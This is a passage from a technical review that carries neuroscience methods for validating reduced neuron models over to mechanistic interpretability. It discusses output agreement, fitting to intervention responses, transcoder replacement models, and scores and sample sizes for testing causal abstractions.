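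Scores can also be very low, even on a much-studied task. Rai and colleagues used one automatic method to look for indirect-object circuits in GPT-2. The circuit they found using sentences with the names in one order scored −0.12 on sentences of that kind, which is worse than overwriting everything, and 0.20 on sentences with the names in the other order. Wang and colleagues' 87 per cent therefore applies only to their circuit and procedure, and doesn't show that this behaviour is easy to isolate.

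### Applying the spike scores to networks

Interpretability researchers could make more use of chance correction. The circuit faithfulness score partly corrects for chance, since its "nothing" baseline excludes performance that remains with every component overwritten, but agreement between answers is not corrected. A rule that always chooses the unrepeated name would agree with GPT-2 small on 99.3 per cent of the original sentences, because the network is right that often. The rule would reproduce none of the network's mistakes, much as the silent neuron model reproduces none of the spikes. Geng and colleagues' 99 per cent came from 100 test prompts, on which the network probably made about one mistake. Researchers who want to claim that a circuit reproduces the network's errors should collect prompts on which the network fails and report agreement on those separately.

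The reliability correction applies only when outputs are random. A language model normally gives the same probabilities each time it receives the same prompt, so a circuit has no random variation to blame for an error in them. But the text people see usually comes from random draws. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3, two of its own answers agree 58 per cent of the time:

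$$0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$$

A circuit with exactly the right probabilities would also agree 58 per cent of the time, while a circuit that always output "yes" would agree 70 per cent of the time. The same bias favours neuron models without randomness. Interpretability researchers can avoid it by comparing the probabilities directly, which a neuroscientist cannot do with a living cell.

Standard test batteries also suit interpretability, but HippoUnit's unit of error does not, because it is based on variation between cells. Like variation between animals, this is too lenient a standard for a model of one individual, and a circuit usually has to explain one particular network. Thresholds such as 85 per cent have no comparable justification in the network's behaviour, so researchers have to justify them by the circuit's intended use. They should also keep some tests out of the search for the circuit,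 since a circuit tuned to a benchmark has the same weakness as the tuned CA1 model.

The spike competition also offers a way to stop good results from hiding bad ones. For a challenge with 12 criteria, Jolivet and colleagues ranked each model's scores from worst to best and gave the worst a weight of one half, the next a quarter, and so on:

$$\Gamma_B=\sum_{k=1}^{12}\frac{C^{(k)}}{2^k}$$

A model that scores 1 on eleven criteria and 0 on the twelfth has an ordinary average of 0.92 but about 0.50 on this measure. Circuit researchers could apply the same weights to groups of prompts. The result would depend on how they chose the groups, so they should publish the separate scores as well.

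### Different algorithms with the same outputs

Even a thorough comparison of outputs does not show how the models produce them. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, then made 100 small networks to implement each algorithm.

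All 600 networks were right at least 96 per cent of the time. Since the answer is only yes or no, any two of them must agree on at least 92 per cent of the lists. A researcher who explained a sorting network with a counting algorithm could therefore report high agreement. But on a measure of how interchangeable two groups of networks are internally, based on their activations, the average was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms.

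## Comparing responses to interventions on the parts that are kept

Sun and Toneva's sorting and counting networks gave almost the same answers but worked differently inside. Researchers can look for such a difference by intervening on both models in the same way and comparing the effects. If the effects match, the models show intervention agreement. The comparison needs a quantity that exists in both models, such as the voltage at one place on a dendrite or the activations after one layer of a network.

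Neuroscientists can fit a reduced model to match the full model's responses to interventions, whereas interpretability researchers have mostly trained theirs to reproduce activations and tested the responses to interventions afterwards.

### Fitting a neuron model to small current steps

Wybo and colleagues start by choosing the places on the detailed model whose voltages the reduced model should reproduce. Each place becomes one compartment. If someone injects small steady currents $\delta i$ at these places and waits for the voltages to settle, the voltage changes $\delta v$ in the detailed model are

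$$\delta v = Z\,\delta i$$

$Z$ is the table of input and transfer resistances for these places. In the reduced model, the equations give the currents in terms of the voltages:

$$G\,\delta v=\delta i$$

$G$ contains the leak, coupling and channel conductances of the compartments. The two models respond identically to every small step if

$$ZG=I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

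For two places, a modeller can invert $Z$, as in the earlier example of the soma and the thin branch. With more places, the compartments have to form a tree, so $G$ can contain couplings only between neighbours. In a passive model with 11 compartments, the equation gives 121 conditions for 21 unknowns (11 leaks and 10 couplings), and a least-squares fit finds the values that come closest to satisfying them. The modeller also has to include the branch points between the chosen places, because three branches that meet would otherwise need a coupling between every pair, which makes a triangle instead of a tree.

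Each entry of $Z$ measures the total effect, by all routes, of a current at one place on the voltage at another. Fitting to $Z$ therefore limits both the error in each connection and the error that builds up across the whole cell.

The fit has four steps:

1. **Leak and coupling.** The modeller blocks the voltage-controlled channels in both models and fits the leak and coupling conductances.
2. **Channels.** The modeller unblocks one type of channel at a time and fits its maximum conductance in each compartment, using the responses at four holding voltages: −75, −55, −35 and −15 mV.
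3. **Capacitance.** With the channels blocked again, a disturbed cell returns to rest through several patterns of voltage that fade at different speeds. The modeller chooses capacitances that give the slowest pattern the right speed and the right relative size at each place.
4. **Resting voltage.** The modeller adjusts the voltage at which each compartment's leak current stops, so that both models rest at the same voltages.

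The second and third steps can come in either order. The last step may produce values that no real membrane could have, so they don't describe the cell.

The holding voltages matter because a channel can have almost no effect on small responses near rest. If a channel has one gating variable $m$, maximum conductance $\bar g$ and reversal potential $E$, its steady current changes with voltage at the rate

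$$\bar g\,\bigl[m_\infty(v)+m'_\infty(v)\,(v-E)\bigr]$$

Suppose a neuron's potassium channels have a total maximal conductance $\bar g=2$ nanosiemens and a reversal potential $E=-90$ mV. They are half open at −35 mV and open along a standard S-shaped curve with a slope factor of 10 mV. Their steady current changes with voltage at a rate of about 0.09 nanosiemens at −75 mV, near rest, and 3.75 nanosiemens at −35 mV. Halving the number of channels would hardly change the response near rest, so a model fitted only to responses there could get the number badly wrong.

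For channels with two gating variables, Wybo and colleagues use 16 combinations of the gates' values at the four voltages. They recommend staying within the range the channel occupies during normal activity, because otherwise the fit may favour states the cell never reaches.

### Testing the fit with spikes

A spike changes the voltage far more than a small step does, so the fit does not guarantee that the reduced model will spike correctly. Wybo and colleagues therefore tested the reduced models on large, fast events.

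In one test, they placed clusters of synapses at random points on a layer 5 pyramidal cell and a Purkinje cell, a large neuron in the cerebellum. Within a window of 6 milliseconds, 97 per cent of spikes matched for the pyramidal cell and 89 per cent for the Purkinje cell. However, they compared the reduced models with simplified versions of the detailed ones, in which they had replaced the voltage-controlled channels in the dendrites with a constant leak and kept such channels only in the soma. The clusters were also at the places where the reduced models had compartments. The result shows that the method works well for passive dendrites with strongly nonlinear synapses, but the test didn't measure how well the reduced models match the complete cells.

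Another test kept the dendritic channels. It produced a calcium spike and a burst in a layer 5 cell by pairing input at the soma with input to the upper dendrites, as Amsalem and colleagues did. A model with the apical dendrite reduced to 11 compartments reproduced the burst, but it needed compartments every 100 micrometres along the trunk so that spikes from the soma could travel up to the calcium-rich region.

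The group then left out the trunk compartments, which reduced the model to five compartments. The dendrite still produced a calcium spike, but the paired inputs no longer produced a burst at the soma. Wybo and colleagues think this was probably because too little of the signal carried by sodium channels passed between the soma and the upper dendrites. Both reduced models came from the same kind of small-step fit, and the difference between them became clear only when the test involved spikes.

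The group also tested basal dendrites under continuous random input, with the cell firing between 0 and 8 times a second. Accuracy improved until there were about three compartments per 100 micrometres of dendrite. Spike trains matched about 10 per cent better when the reduced model had active rather than passive dendrites. These numbers come from one type of cell, so a modeller working on another type should repeat the test with increasing numbers of compartments.

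If recordings are available, a modeller can also measure $Z$ in a living cell and skip the detailed model. In one comparison, fitting the reduced model directly to recordings gave a smaller error than fitting a detailed model and then reducing it, because fitting and reducing each added error. Direct fitting is attractive to someone who mainly wants to understand the cell, but without a detailed model they can't try interventions that nobody can perform in the laboratory.

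### Moving synapses off a removed branch

A reduced model may have no compartment for a branch that receives synapses. The modeller then has to move those synapses to the nearest remaining compartment on the way to the soma. As in Neuron_Reduce, the lower input resistance there makes the synapse too strong. Wybo and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the synapse's conductance by

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+\Delta z\,g_{\text{avg}}}$$

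where $\Delta z$ is the input resistance at the old place minus that at the new one, and $g_{\text{avg}}$ is the synapse's average conductance. The correct factor really depends on the conductance at each moment. A constant factor works only if the fluctuations $\delta g(t)$ around the average satisfy

$$\Delta z\,|\delta g(t)|\ll 1+\Delta z\,g_{\text{avg}}$$

For example, moving a synapse from a place with an input resistance of 510 megaohms to one with 110 megaohms gives $\Delta z=400$ megaohms. If the average conductance is 1 nanosiemens, the factor based on that average is 0.71. It stays within 3 per cent of the correct factor when the conductance varies only between 0.9 and 1.1 nanosiemens. But if the conductance briefly reaches 5 nanosiemens, the correct factor is 0.33, and the moved synapse is more than twice as strong as it should be.

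Removing a thick branch, where the input resistance changes little, is therefore safer than removing a thin one. A thin branch may still be removable if its synapses are steadily active. NMDA spikes break the condition because they depend on a large, sudden rise in conductance. For one isolated cluster of synapses, Wybo and colleagues could restore the NMDA spike by also changing the voltage dependence and reversal potential of the receptors.

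When a whole subtree with 200 synapses was removed, the single-synapse formula did not preserve the number of synapses needed to start an NMDA spike in the remaining compartment. A correction calculated for all the synapses together preserved that number, but the error stayed small only when the average $\Delta z$ times the average conductance was well below 1.

### Where a reduced pallidal neuron fails

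Whether a reduced model passes can depend on where the modeller intervenes. Hendrickson (2010), in *Morphologically simplified conductance based neuron models*, studied a detailed model of a neuron in the globus pallidus, a region deep in the brain that helps to control movement. Hendrickson collapsed the model's dendrites in two ways, one that kept the branching pattern and one that merged everything into unbranched dendrites, and left all other parameters unchanged.

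| Input | Branched reduced models | Unbranched reduced models |
|---|---|---|
| At the soma | Generally matched | Generally matched |
| On the dendrites | Matched better than the unbranched models | Matched less well |
| On the dendrites, causing sodium spikes there | Not accurate | Not accurate |

Testing these models only by injecting current at the soma would have given little reason to prefer one to another. Refitting the channels after collapsing the tree, which Hendrickson did not do, might have avoided some of the dendritic errors. Wybo and colleagues refitted the channels in their models and reproduced several active events with few compartments. But their models succeeded when they had compartments where the event took place and along its route, and the unbranched pallidal models lacked such compartments.

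Results for other cells are similar. *Development of modified cable models to simulate accurate neuronal active behaviors* (2014) compares detailed models of spinal motoneurons with versions reduced to a single unbranched cable, and concludes that the reduced models are unwarranted when the dendritic channels are active.

Hendrickson still recommends unbranched models for quickly finding parameters that fit recordings from the soma. A second study by Hendrickson used them to fit three real pallidal neurons. Adjusting only the numbers of channels left errors that no search could remove, but letting the channels' speeds and voltage dependence vary reduced those errors. Some of these properties shifted in the same direction in several cells, which suggests that the standard channel descriptions were wrong. This inference is reasonable because the unbranched models generally matched the detailed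 one at the soma. However, the new channel properties might partly compensate for the missing branches, so the inference would be stronger if they also improved the fit of the detailed model.

### Replacement models built from learned features

Besides attention heads, each layer of a language model has a block of artificial neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position in the text separately. Individual MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the MLPs in Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer research model with a larger set of features that people can more easily label.

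The features belong to a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that predicts the MLPs' outputs from their inputs. A feature takes its input from the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of feature activations at layer $\ell'$ and the weights $W^{\ell'\to\ell}$ determine what those features add at layer $\ell$. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and real outputs, plus a penalty for having many active features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active at a time.

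A replacement model uses these predictions in place of every MLP. Its most likely next word matched the original network's in about half of the test cases. The researchers excluded words that the network predicted wrongly or with more than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary text.

Half is too low for studying the network closely, so Ameisen and colleagues built a local replacement model for each prompt. They recorded the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs at every layer and position, and added it back as a constant called an error term. They also froze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale activations between layers. The local replacement model then exactly reproduces all the network's activations and outputs on that prompt.

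The exact match gives no evidence about mechanism. Suppose an MLP calculates $x^2$, and its replacement calculates $4x$. At $x=3$ the MLP gives 9 and the replacement gives 12, so an error term of −3 makes them equal. If $x$ rises to 4, the MLP gives 16 but the replacement with the same error term gives 13, because the error term corrects the output at $x=3$ but not the slope.

Wybo and colleagues make a similar correction when they adjust the leak to give the full and reduced models the same resting voltage. But they do this last, after fitting the reduced model's responses to small steps. The local replacement model gets the correction without that earlier fit, so researchers have to test how it responds to interventions.

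### Tracing effects and testing them

On a single prompt, the local replacement model is simple enough for researchers to draw as a graph. The features are nodes, and each connection shows how much one feature directly raises or lowers another. Ameisen and colleagues also calculate each feature's indirect influence by adding up all the paths between nodes:

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

$A$ contains the sizes of the direct effects, scaled so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. Inverting a matrix turns direct connections into total effects, as in the neuron models.

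The graphs are hypotheses, which researchers test by changing features inside the original network. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed one path that computed the last digit and others that estimated the size of the answer. When researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. This suggests that there is a separate path for the last digit. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that would follow from adding 6 and 6.

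A more systematic test removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between the graphs' influence scores and the measured effects was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which effects are large. The test used the absolute sizes of the effects, so it did not check whether the graphs correctly showed which features raise others and which lower them.

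Other aspects of the method make its tests easier to pass. If feature A excites B in a graph, and B excites C, then changing A will almost automatically change B, because the experimenter adds A's contribution to the same activations that B takes its input from. Only the effects on C and on the output are real evidence. The researchers also usually changed several related features together, often reversed their activations instead of setting them to zero, and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. They needed such strong changes partly because a group of features captures only some of the mechanism it represents.

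These experiments kept attention patterns frozen in both models, so they cannot detect whether changing a feature would normally make the network attend to a different word. Ameisen and colleagues found that freezing attention makes the graphs almost useless for some prompts. In a multiple-choice question, for instance, the graph showed that the network copied the letter "B" but not how it had determined that B was correct.

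### How errors grow across layers

To test the local replacement model as a whole, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed it and the original network in the same way, then compared the resulting changes in activations at each later layer. One layer after the perturbation, the cosine similarity between the changes was about 0.8, where 1 means they have the same direction and 0 means their directions are unrelated. The normalised squared error was about 0.4.

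These two numbers fit together. If $\delta_D$ and $\delta_R$ are the changes in the detailed and reduced models, and their cosine similarity is $c$, then

$$\frac{|\delta_R-\delta_D|^2}{|\delta_D|^2}\;\ge\;1-c^2$$

When $c=0.8$, the smallest possible error is 0.36, so an error of 0.4 after one layer suggests that the replacement's response was about the right size and that most of the error was in its direction.

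The errors then compounded. After several more layers, the directions agreed much less and the sizes could be extremely wrong. The researchers suspect that the frozen rescaling factors are the cause. In the intact network, these factors respond to a disturbance and can limit its growth, but in the local replacement model they stay constant.

Transcoders with more features reproduced the network's next word more often, but their responses to disturbances were slightly less faithful in direction and much less faithful in size. Someone who chose a transcoder by comparing outputs would have picked the largest one, even though it was not the best model of how changes spread.

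Compounding errors also affect a network's outputs when no one intervenes on it. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image model stayed close to its original accuracy when transcoders replaced only its last layers, but lost accuracy when they replaced all the layers for every part of the image. A good replacement for one layer is therefore weak evidence that a chain of replacements will work.

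### The same outputs through a different mechanism

A transcoder can also learn a mechanism that the network does not have. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed this with a network that returns the absolute value of each input separately. In 5 per cent of the training examples the input was the same point $p$, whose first three values were 1 and whose other values were 0. The transcoder learned a special feature for this point:

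$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. With $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, this feature alone produces the correct output at $p$. The network's own mechanism would need three active features there, so the penalty on active features favours the single feature. But the transcoder has made three independent inputs depend on one another. If the first input drops from 1 to 0.9, the network's first three outputs become 0.9, 1 and 1, while the feature's all become 0.9.

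A simplified model can also use fewer features by skipping a step of the original computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a small network that decides whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. The network's first layer computes the two parts, and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the activations on all 16 possible inputs with no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly, because an active feature can contribute to later layers at little or no extra penalty.

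An intervention could reveal this mistake, which comparing outputs on ordinary inputs would always miss. If researchers erased the first layer's results before the second layer used them, the network would no longer produce the answer. The transcoder's features would still produce it, because they had already read the inputs.

It is less certain whether this often happens in language models. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, circuits from a cross-layer transcoder relied almost entirely on the first two layers, while circuits from separate transcoders for each layer used all the layers about equally. Nobody knows the network's true circuit, so the difference doesn't prove which account is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed that their method can hide a chain of features that reinforce one another. They accepted this partly because shorter paths are easier to understand,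 but that also makes a shortcut look like an improvement.

Researchers still use agreement in outputs to rule out problems with the replacement. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found no circuit for extracting information in a 0.6-billion-parameter language model. It concluded that a poor decomposition could not explain the missing circuit, because the replacement model's most likely next word matched the original's 98.7 per cent of the time. That conclusion is too strong, since the replacement might produce the same words without using the circuit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same objection to output tests in general. Measuring a feature's effect in the original network is a better check because the replacement does not determine the result.

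Researchers have begun to make this distinction when they define success. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) separates the accuracy of each predicted MLP output from the performance of the complete replacement model. It also holds that disturbing the replacement should have the same effect as disturbing the original. But its two scores for the complete model, next-word agreement and Kullback–Leibler divergence, compare only outputs.

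### Applying the neuron method to networks

Interpretability researchers can copy the idea of fitting responses. Olah did something close to this by penalising the difference between the Jacobians of the network and the transcoder. A Jacobian shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, so $Z$ is the Jacobian of a cell's voltages with respect to the injected currents. The penalty removed the false feature almost completely, though it slightly distorted some of the remaining features. Olah describes these results as very preliminary.

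A layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has nearly 17 million slopes for each word of each prompt, which is too many to compare directly. Olah's method compares the two models' responses to random directions $v$ instead, and penalises

$$|J_{\text{network}}\,v-J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v|^2$$

On average this is proportional to the squared difference between the complete tables, and using it makes the method computationally feasible. A more basic problem is deciding what the simplified model should match. Every resistance in $Z$ is a real property of the cell model, so the reduced model should reproduce it, but some slopes in a network may be interference between features that share neurons. Olah expects that a clear account of the mechanism should leave those slopes out, so a perfect match might be the wrong goal. Nobody has a reliable rule for deciding which slopes matter.

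Olah's penalty also covers only one layer at a time. The neuron fit uses total effects between distant places, so it accounts for errors that accumulate along the way. To do the same for networks, researchers would have to compare responses several layers after the disturbance and train on those as well. Because of the compounding errors in *Circuit Tracing*, this is the most useful part of the neuron method to try, although it would take more computing time.

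Fitting at several operating points is harder to do in interpretability. A compartment's voltage varies along a single scale, and four holding voltages can cover most of it. A network enters a different state for each prompt, with thousands of activations changing together. Researchers can only sample these states, so they need varied prompts, including some from the conditions where they want to rely on the explanation. Repeated examples are especially unhelpful. In Olah's experiments, the false feature became stronger with more repetition and with a larger penalty on active features.

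The neuroscience practice of fitting a model to small changes and then testing it on large ones transfers well to interpretability. If researchers trained a replacement to match small disturbances, its success on similar ones is weak evidence that it will match larger ones, just as a correct response to a current step was weak evidence about bursts. They should increase the size of the disturbance gradually and report where agreement breaks down, by size and by the number of layers crossed. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) presents a statistical method for comparing matched interventions and makes the range of disturbances explicit. Results at its setting for mild activation swaps, $p=0.1$, support a different claim from results at its setting for severe swaps, $p=0.5$.

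The large changes should also be ones that could plausibly occur. A living neuron receives bursts of synaptic input, so a modeller can use those. Multiplying a feature by −5 may put a network in a state that no prompt would produce, and a disagreement between the network and its simplified model might not matter there. An interchange intervention, which swaps in a value from another prompt, is usually safer, but the resulting combination of activations may still be one that no prompt would produce. Error terms are another obstacle because they stay constant when researchers change a feature in the local replacement model, whereas the activity they stand for could respond to the same change in the network.

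## Testing the parts that are left out

Tests on the variables a model keeps cannot show whether the parts it omits matter. A reduced neuron model can respond correctly to every current that enters the parts it keeps and still be wrong when something changes in a part it omits.

### Removing the trunk of a dendrite

One example is a passive neuron model with three compartments in a row: the soma, the trunk of a dendrite and its tip. Their leak conductances are 10, 2 and 2 nanosiemens. A coupling of 10 nanosiemens joins the soma to the trunk, and one of 4 nanosiemens joins the trunk to the tip. A modeller wants to keep only the soma and the tip.

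For steady currents, the trunk's voltage follows from the voltages of its neighbours. If $v$ is a change in voltage from rest and $I$ is a current injected into the trunk, then

$$v_{\text{trunk}}=\frac{10\,v_{\text{soma}}+4\,v_{\text{tip}}+I}{2+10+4}$$

Substituting this into the other two equations removes the trunk. The reduced model has a leak of 11.25 nanosiemens at the soma, a leak of 2.5 at the tip and a direct coupling of 2.5 between them. Its resistances are

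$$\begin{pmatrix}13.75&-2.5\\-2.5&5\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\text{nS}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}80&40\\40&220\end{pmatrix}\text{M}\Omega$$

The three-compartment model has exactly the same values, so the two models agree for any combination of steady currents at the soma and the tip. The reduced model can also represent a current into the missing trunk if the modeller puts 62.5 per cent of it into the soma and 25 per cent into the tip, and drops the rest to account for the trunk's own leak. A trunk current of 100 picoamperes then raises the soma's voltage by 6 millivolts in both models.

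Now suppose an inhibitory synapse opens on the trunk and doubles the trunk's leak to 4 nanosiemens. The true transfer resistance between tip and soma falls to 32.3 megaohms, but the reduced model still gives 40, which is 24 per cent too high. Injecting currents at the soma and tip before the synapse opened could not have revealed this problem, because the reduced model passes all those tests without error. To represent the open synapse, the modeller would have to change both of the reduced model's leaks and its coupling together.

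In a passive model, the modeller can calculate such errors in advance. If the conductance at an omitted place $o$ rises by $\Delta$, the transfer resistance between two kept places $a$ and $b$ becomes

$$Z'_{ab}=Z_{ab}-\frac{\Delta\,Z_{ao}\,Z_{ob}}{1+\Delta\,Z_{oo}}$$

In the example, the trunk has a transfer resistance of 60 megaohms to the soma and 80 to the tip, and an input resistance of 120, which gives the 32.3. A modeller can use the formula to rank the omitted parts without further simulation. A part with a low transfer resistance to every kept place is fairly safe to leave out. The formula does not cover voltage-controlled channels, which can make an omitted trunk matter much more. Wybo and colleagues' model of a layer 5 cell stopped firing its burst of spikes when they left out the trunk compartments.

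### Absorbed parts and unused parts

A modeller who removes the trunk still accounts for its effect through the reduced model's leaks and coupling, which stay valid as long as the real trunk keeps its original properties. Someone who leaves an attention head out of a circuit, however, usually claims that the head is irrelevant to the task.

These claims need different tests. To test an absorbed part such as the trunk, the modeller should change it as it might change in use, for example by opening synapses on it, and measure the reduced model's error. To test a supposedly unused part, researchers can overwrite its activity and check that the output stays the same. The trunk would fail this second test, because holding it at its resting voltage cuts the tip off from the soma and reduces the transfer resistance from 40 megaohms to zero. That would not be a reason to reject the reduction, since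 nobody claimed that the trunk was unused.

### Testing the tests on systems with known explanations

Tests of explanations are hard to check because nobody knows the correct explanation of a brain or a large trained network. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying popular neuroscience analysis methods to a classic computer chip, which engineers understand at every level. They could run any experiment they liked on the chip, but the methods did not recover meaningful high-level properties of it.

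Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, used known systems to compare ways of scoring an explanation. They built ten pairs of detailed and reduced models:

- a gas of particles and the gas laws
- individual predators and prey, and equations for their total numbers
- heat flow in one dimension
- heat flow in two dimensions
- a simulated magnet and a simpler grid model of it
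- a small transformer and the sorting program it runs
- a network of genes and a two-variable rule
- a logic circuit at the level of wires and of gates
- a transistor circuit and its logic
- the MOS 6502 microprocessor at three levels of detail

For each pair, they wrote a correct mapping and several deliberately wrong versions. In the gene network, the correct rule is that a signal in one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours. One wrong version reverses the rule, and another reads the result from cells that are not neighbours. None of the ten systems is a neuron, and the transformer is the only artificial neural network. A compiler produced its weights from a program, so it is probably tidier than a network that learned its task.

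Méloux and colleagues tried more than thirty scores. Some compare outputs, others compare how sensitive the two models are to their inputs or what information their variables carry, and the rest use interventions. They scaled every score from 0 for no error to 1 for the largest error, and required at most 0.10 for a correct explanation and at least 0.15 for a wrong one. They could calculate many of the scores for only a few systems. Several information scores and sensitivity indices gave high errors to correct explanations, while other scores missed many wrong ones. Scores based on causal abstraction worked on the most systems and best separated correct explanations from wrong ones.

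### The causal abstraction error

Méloux and colleagues recommend a score of their own, the causal abstraction error. It is the average violation of the consistency condition over randomly chosen interventions $i$:

$$\text{CAE}=\mathbb E_i\Bigl[d\bigl(\tau(\text{Run}(D_i)),\ \text{Run}(R_{\omega(i)})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between the two results. This error resembles the graded one that Geiger and colleagues proposed, except that some interventions also overwrite the detailed model's unmapped variables with random values. The reduced model has no counterpart to those variables, so overwriting them doesn't affect it. If they influence the detailed model's result, the two results differ and the error rises.

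The error can also show where a reduced model stops working. For a thin simulated gas of 128 particles, the ideal gas law had an error of about 0.02, which rose to almost 1 as the gas became denser. The Van der Waals equation, which allows for the particles' size and attraction, stayed accurate up to higher densities before it failed too. A neuroscientist could similarly plot a reduced neuron model's error against the strength of its input.

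However, most of the ten systems had no unmapped variables to test, because Méloux and colleagues had either mapped each variable or declared it "internal", which exempts it from the test, much as a modeller might exempt the trunk. In one appendix they list two systems with unmapped variables, the gene network and the logic circuit, but in another they state that the logic circuit has none. The evidence that testing omitted parts helps therefore comes mainly from six small models that they built to contain specific failures.

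| Failure | What is wrong | Interchange intervention accuracy | Causal abstraction error, unmapped parts untouched | Full causal abstraction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | An unmapped resource affects the final number of prey | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Backup path | Two unmapped switches can turn the output on | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Wrong intermediate value | The middle variable is wrong, and the next step compensates | Missed | Detected | Detected |
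| False link | The output supposedly depends on the middle variable but does not | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Unreached value | The rule is wrong for a value the middle variable never takes | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Missing link | The output depends on the middle variable but supposedly does not | Missed | Detected | Detected |

In the backup model, the output is on if the middle variable is on or if exactly one of the two switches is on. The switches normally agree, so the output copies the middle variable. An experimenter who always set both switches to the same value would never find the backup. Méloux and colleagues give each unmapped variable its own random value, which quickly reveals the backup.

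The third failure is more debatable. The detailed model calculates $m=2x$ and then $z=m+3$. The reduced model calculates $m=3x$ and then $z=\tfrac23m+3$. Suppose a researcher copies $m$ from a run with $x=4$ into a run with $x=1$. The copied value is 8 in the detailed model and 12 in the reduced model, and both output 11. Interchange interventions can therefore never distinguish the two models. Setting $m$ to 6 in both does, because the outputs are then 9 and 7. But the reduced model is wrong only if its $m$ has to equal the detailed model's $m$. If the mapping multiplies by 1.5, the reduced model is exactly right. A researcher who cares only about which variables the network uses, not their scale, might reasonably ignore this failure.

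The results in the last two rows are surprising. Interchange interventions copy only values that occur in some run, so they should miss an error at a value that never occurs. They should catch the missing link, since copying the middle variable changes one model's output but not the other's. Méloux and colleagues found the opposite in both cases and do not explain why. Their conclusion about interchange intervention accuracy may therefore depend partly on how they implemented it. The results in the first two rows are less surprising, because a method that intervenes only on mapped variables cannot detect an influence from unmapped ones.

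Méloux and colleagues rule out some contrived mappings by requiring each low-level variable to belong to at most one high-level variable, but they acknowledge that others can still pass their test. All their reduced models are deterministic, so the results provide little evidence about reduced models with random elements, such as Bast and colleagues' whisker formula.

### How many interventions are enough

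For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell the correct explanation from a wrong one almost every time. The gas needed more because its measurements vary so much from run to run.

Rare errors take longer to find. Méloux and colleagues demonstrated this with transformers that rank the numbers in a list. Their wrong explanation fails only when the first number is the smallest, which happens in one list in $\ell$ if the list has $\ell$ numbers. As they lengthened the lists from 2 to 15 numbers, the interventions they needed grew in proportion to $\ell$. In general, if an explanation fails on a fraction $p$ of interventions, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ attempts is

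$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Thirty interventions have a 96 per cent chance of revealing an error that occurs one time in ten, but only a 26 per cent chance of revealing one that occurs one time in a hundred. A 95 per cent chance of finding the rarer error requires 299 interventions. This number does not depend on the size of the network, although each run of a larger network takes more computation.

The figure of 30 is also optimistic because Méloux and colleagues had a correct explanation for comparison and repeated each measurement 100 times. Someone with a new explanation has only its score to go by. An explanation that is completely wrong 5 per cent of the time and perfect otherwise has an error of 0.05, well within the 0.10 limit for a correct one.

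A researcher also has to decide when to stop testing. Many people check the score after 100 interventions, then after 500, and stop once it looks good. Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow for this, because people are more likely to stop after a lucky run. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee uses a confidence sequence, a range that the researcher updates after every intervention. With 95 per cent probability, the true average stays inside the range at every update, so the researcher can stop at any time.

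The most efficient version works like a series of bets. For each possible value $m$ of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that $m$ is wrong. After $n$ scores $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$, each between 0 and 1, the gambler has

$$K_n(m)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_t(Y_t-m)\bigr)$$

The gambler chooses the size and direction of each bet, $\lambda_t$, before seeing the score. If $m$ is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The method rejects every $m$ for which the gambler reaches 20. The remaining values form the 95 per cent range.

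When scores vary little, the range shrinks quickly. Asiaee reduced one layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256 and made mild swaps, in which each unit had a 10 per cent chance of taking its value from another image. Asiaee needed 64 interventions to establish that the two networks agreed at least 90 per cent of the time, while a simpler method that ignores variation in the scores needed 1,141.

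A researcher can also use the procedure to search for failures. The researcher chooses suspicious interventions more often than originally planned, then weights each result by its planned probability divided by its actual probability. The weighted average still estimates the average under the original plan. In the digit example, this roughly doubled the number of interventions needed, from 64 to 131. Searching this way is more useful for finding rare errors than for confirming a good score.

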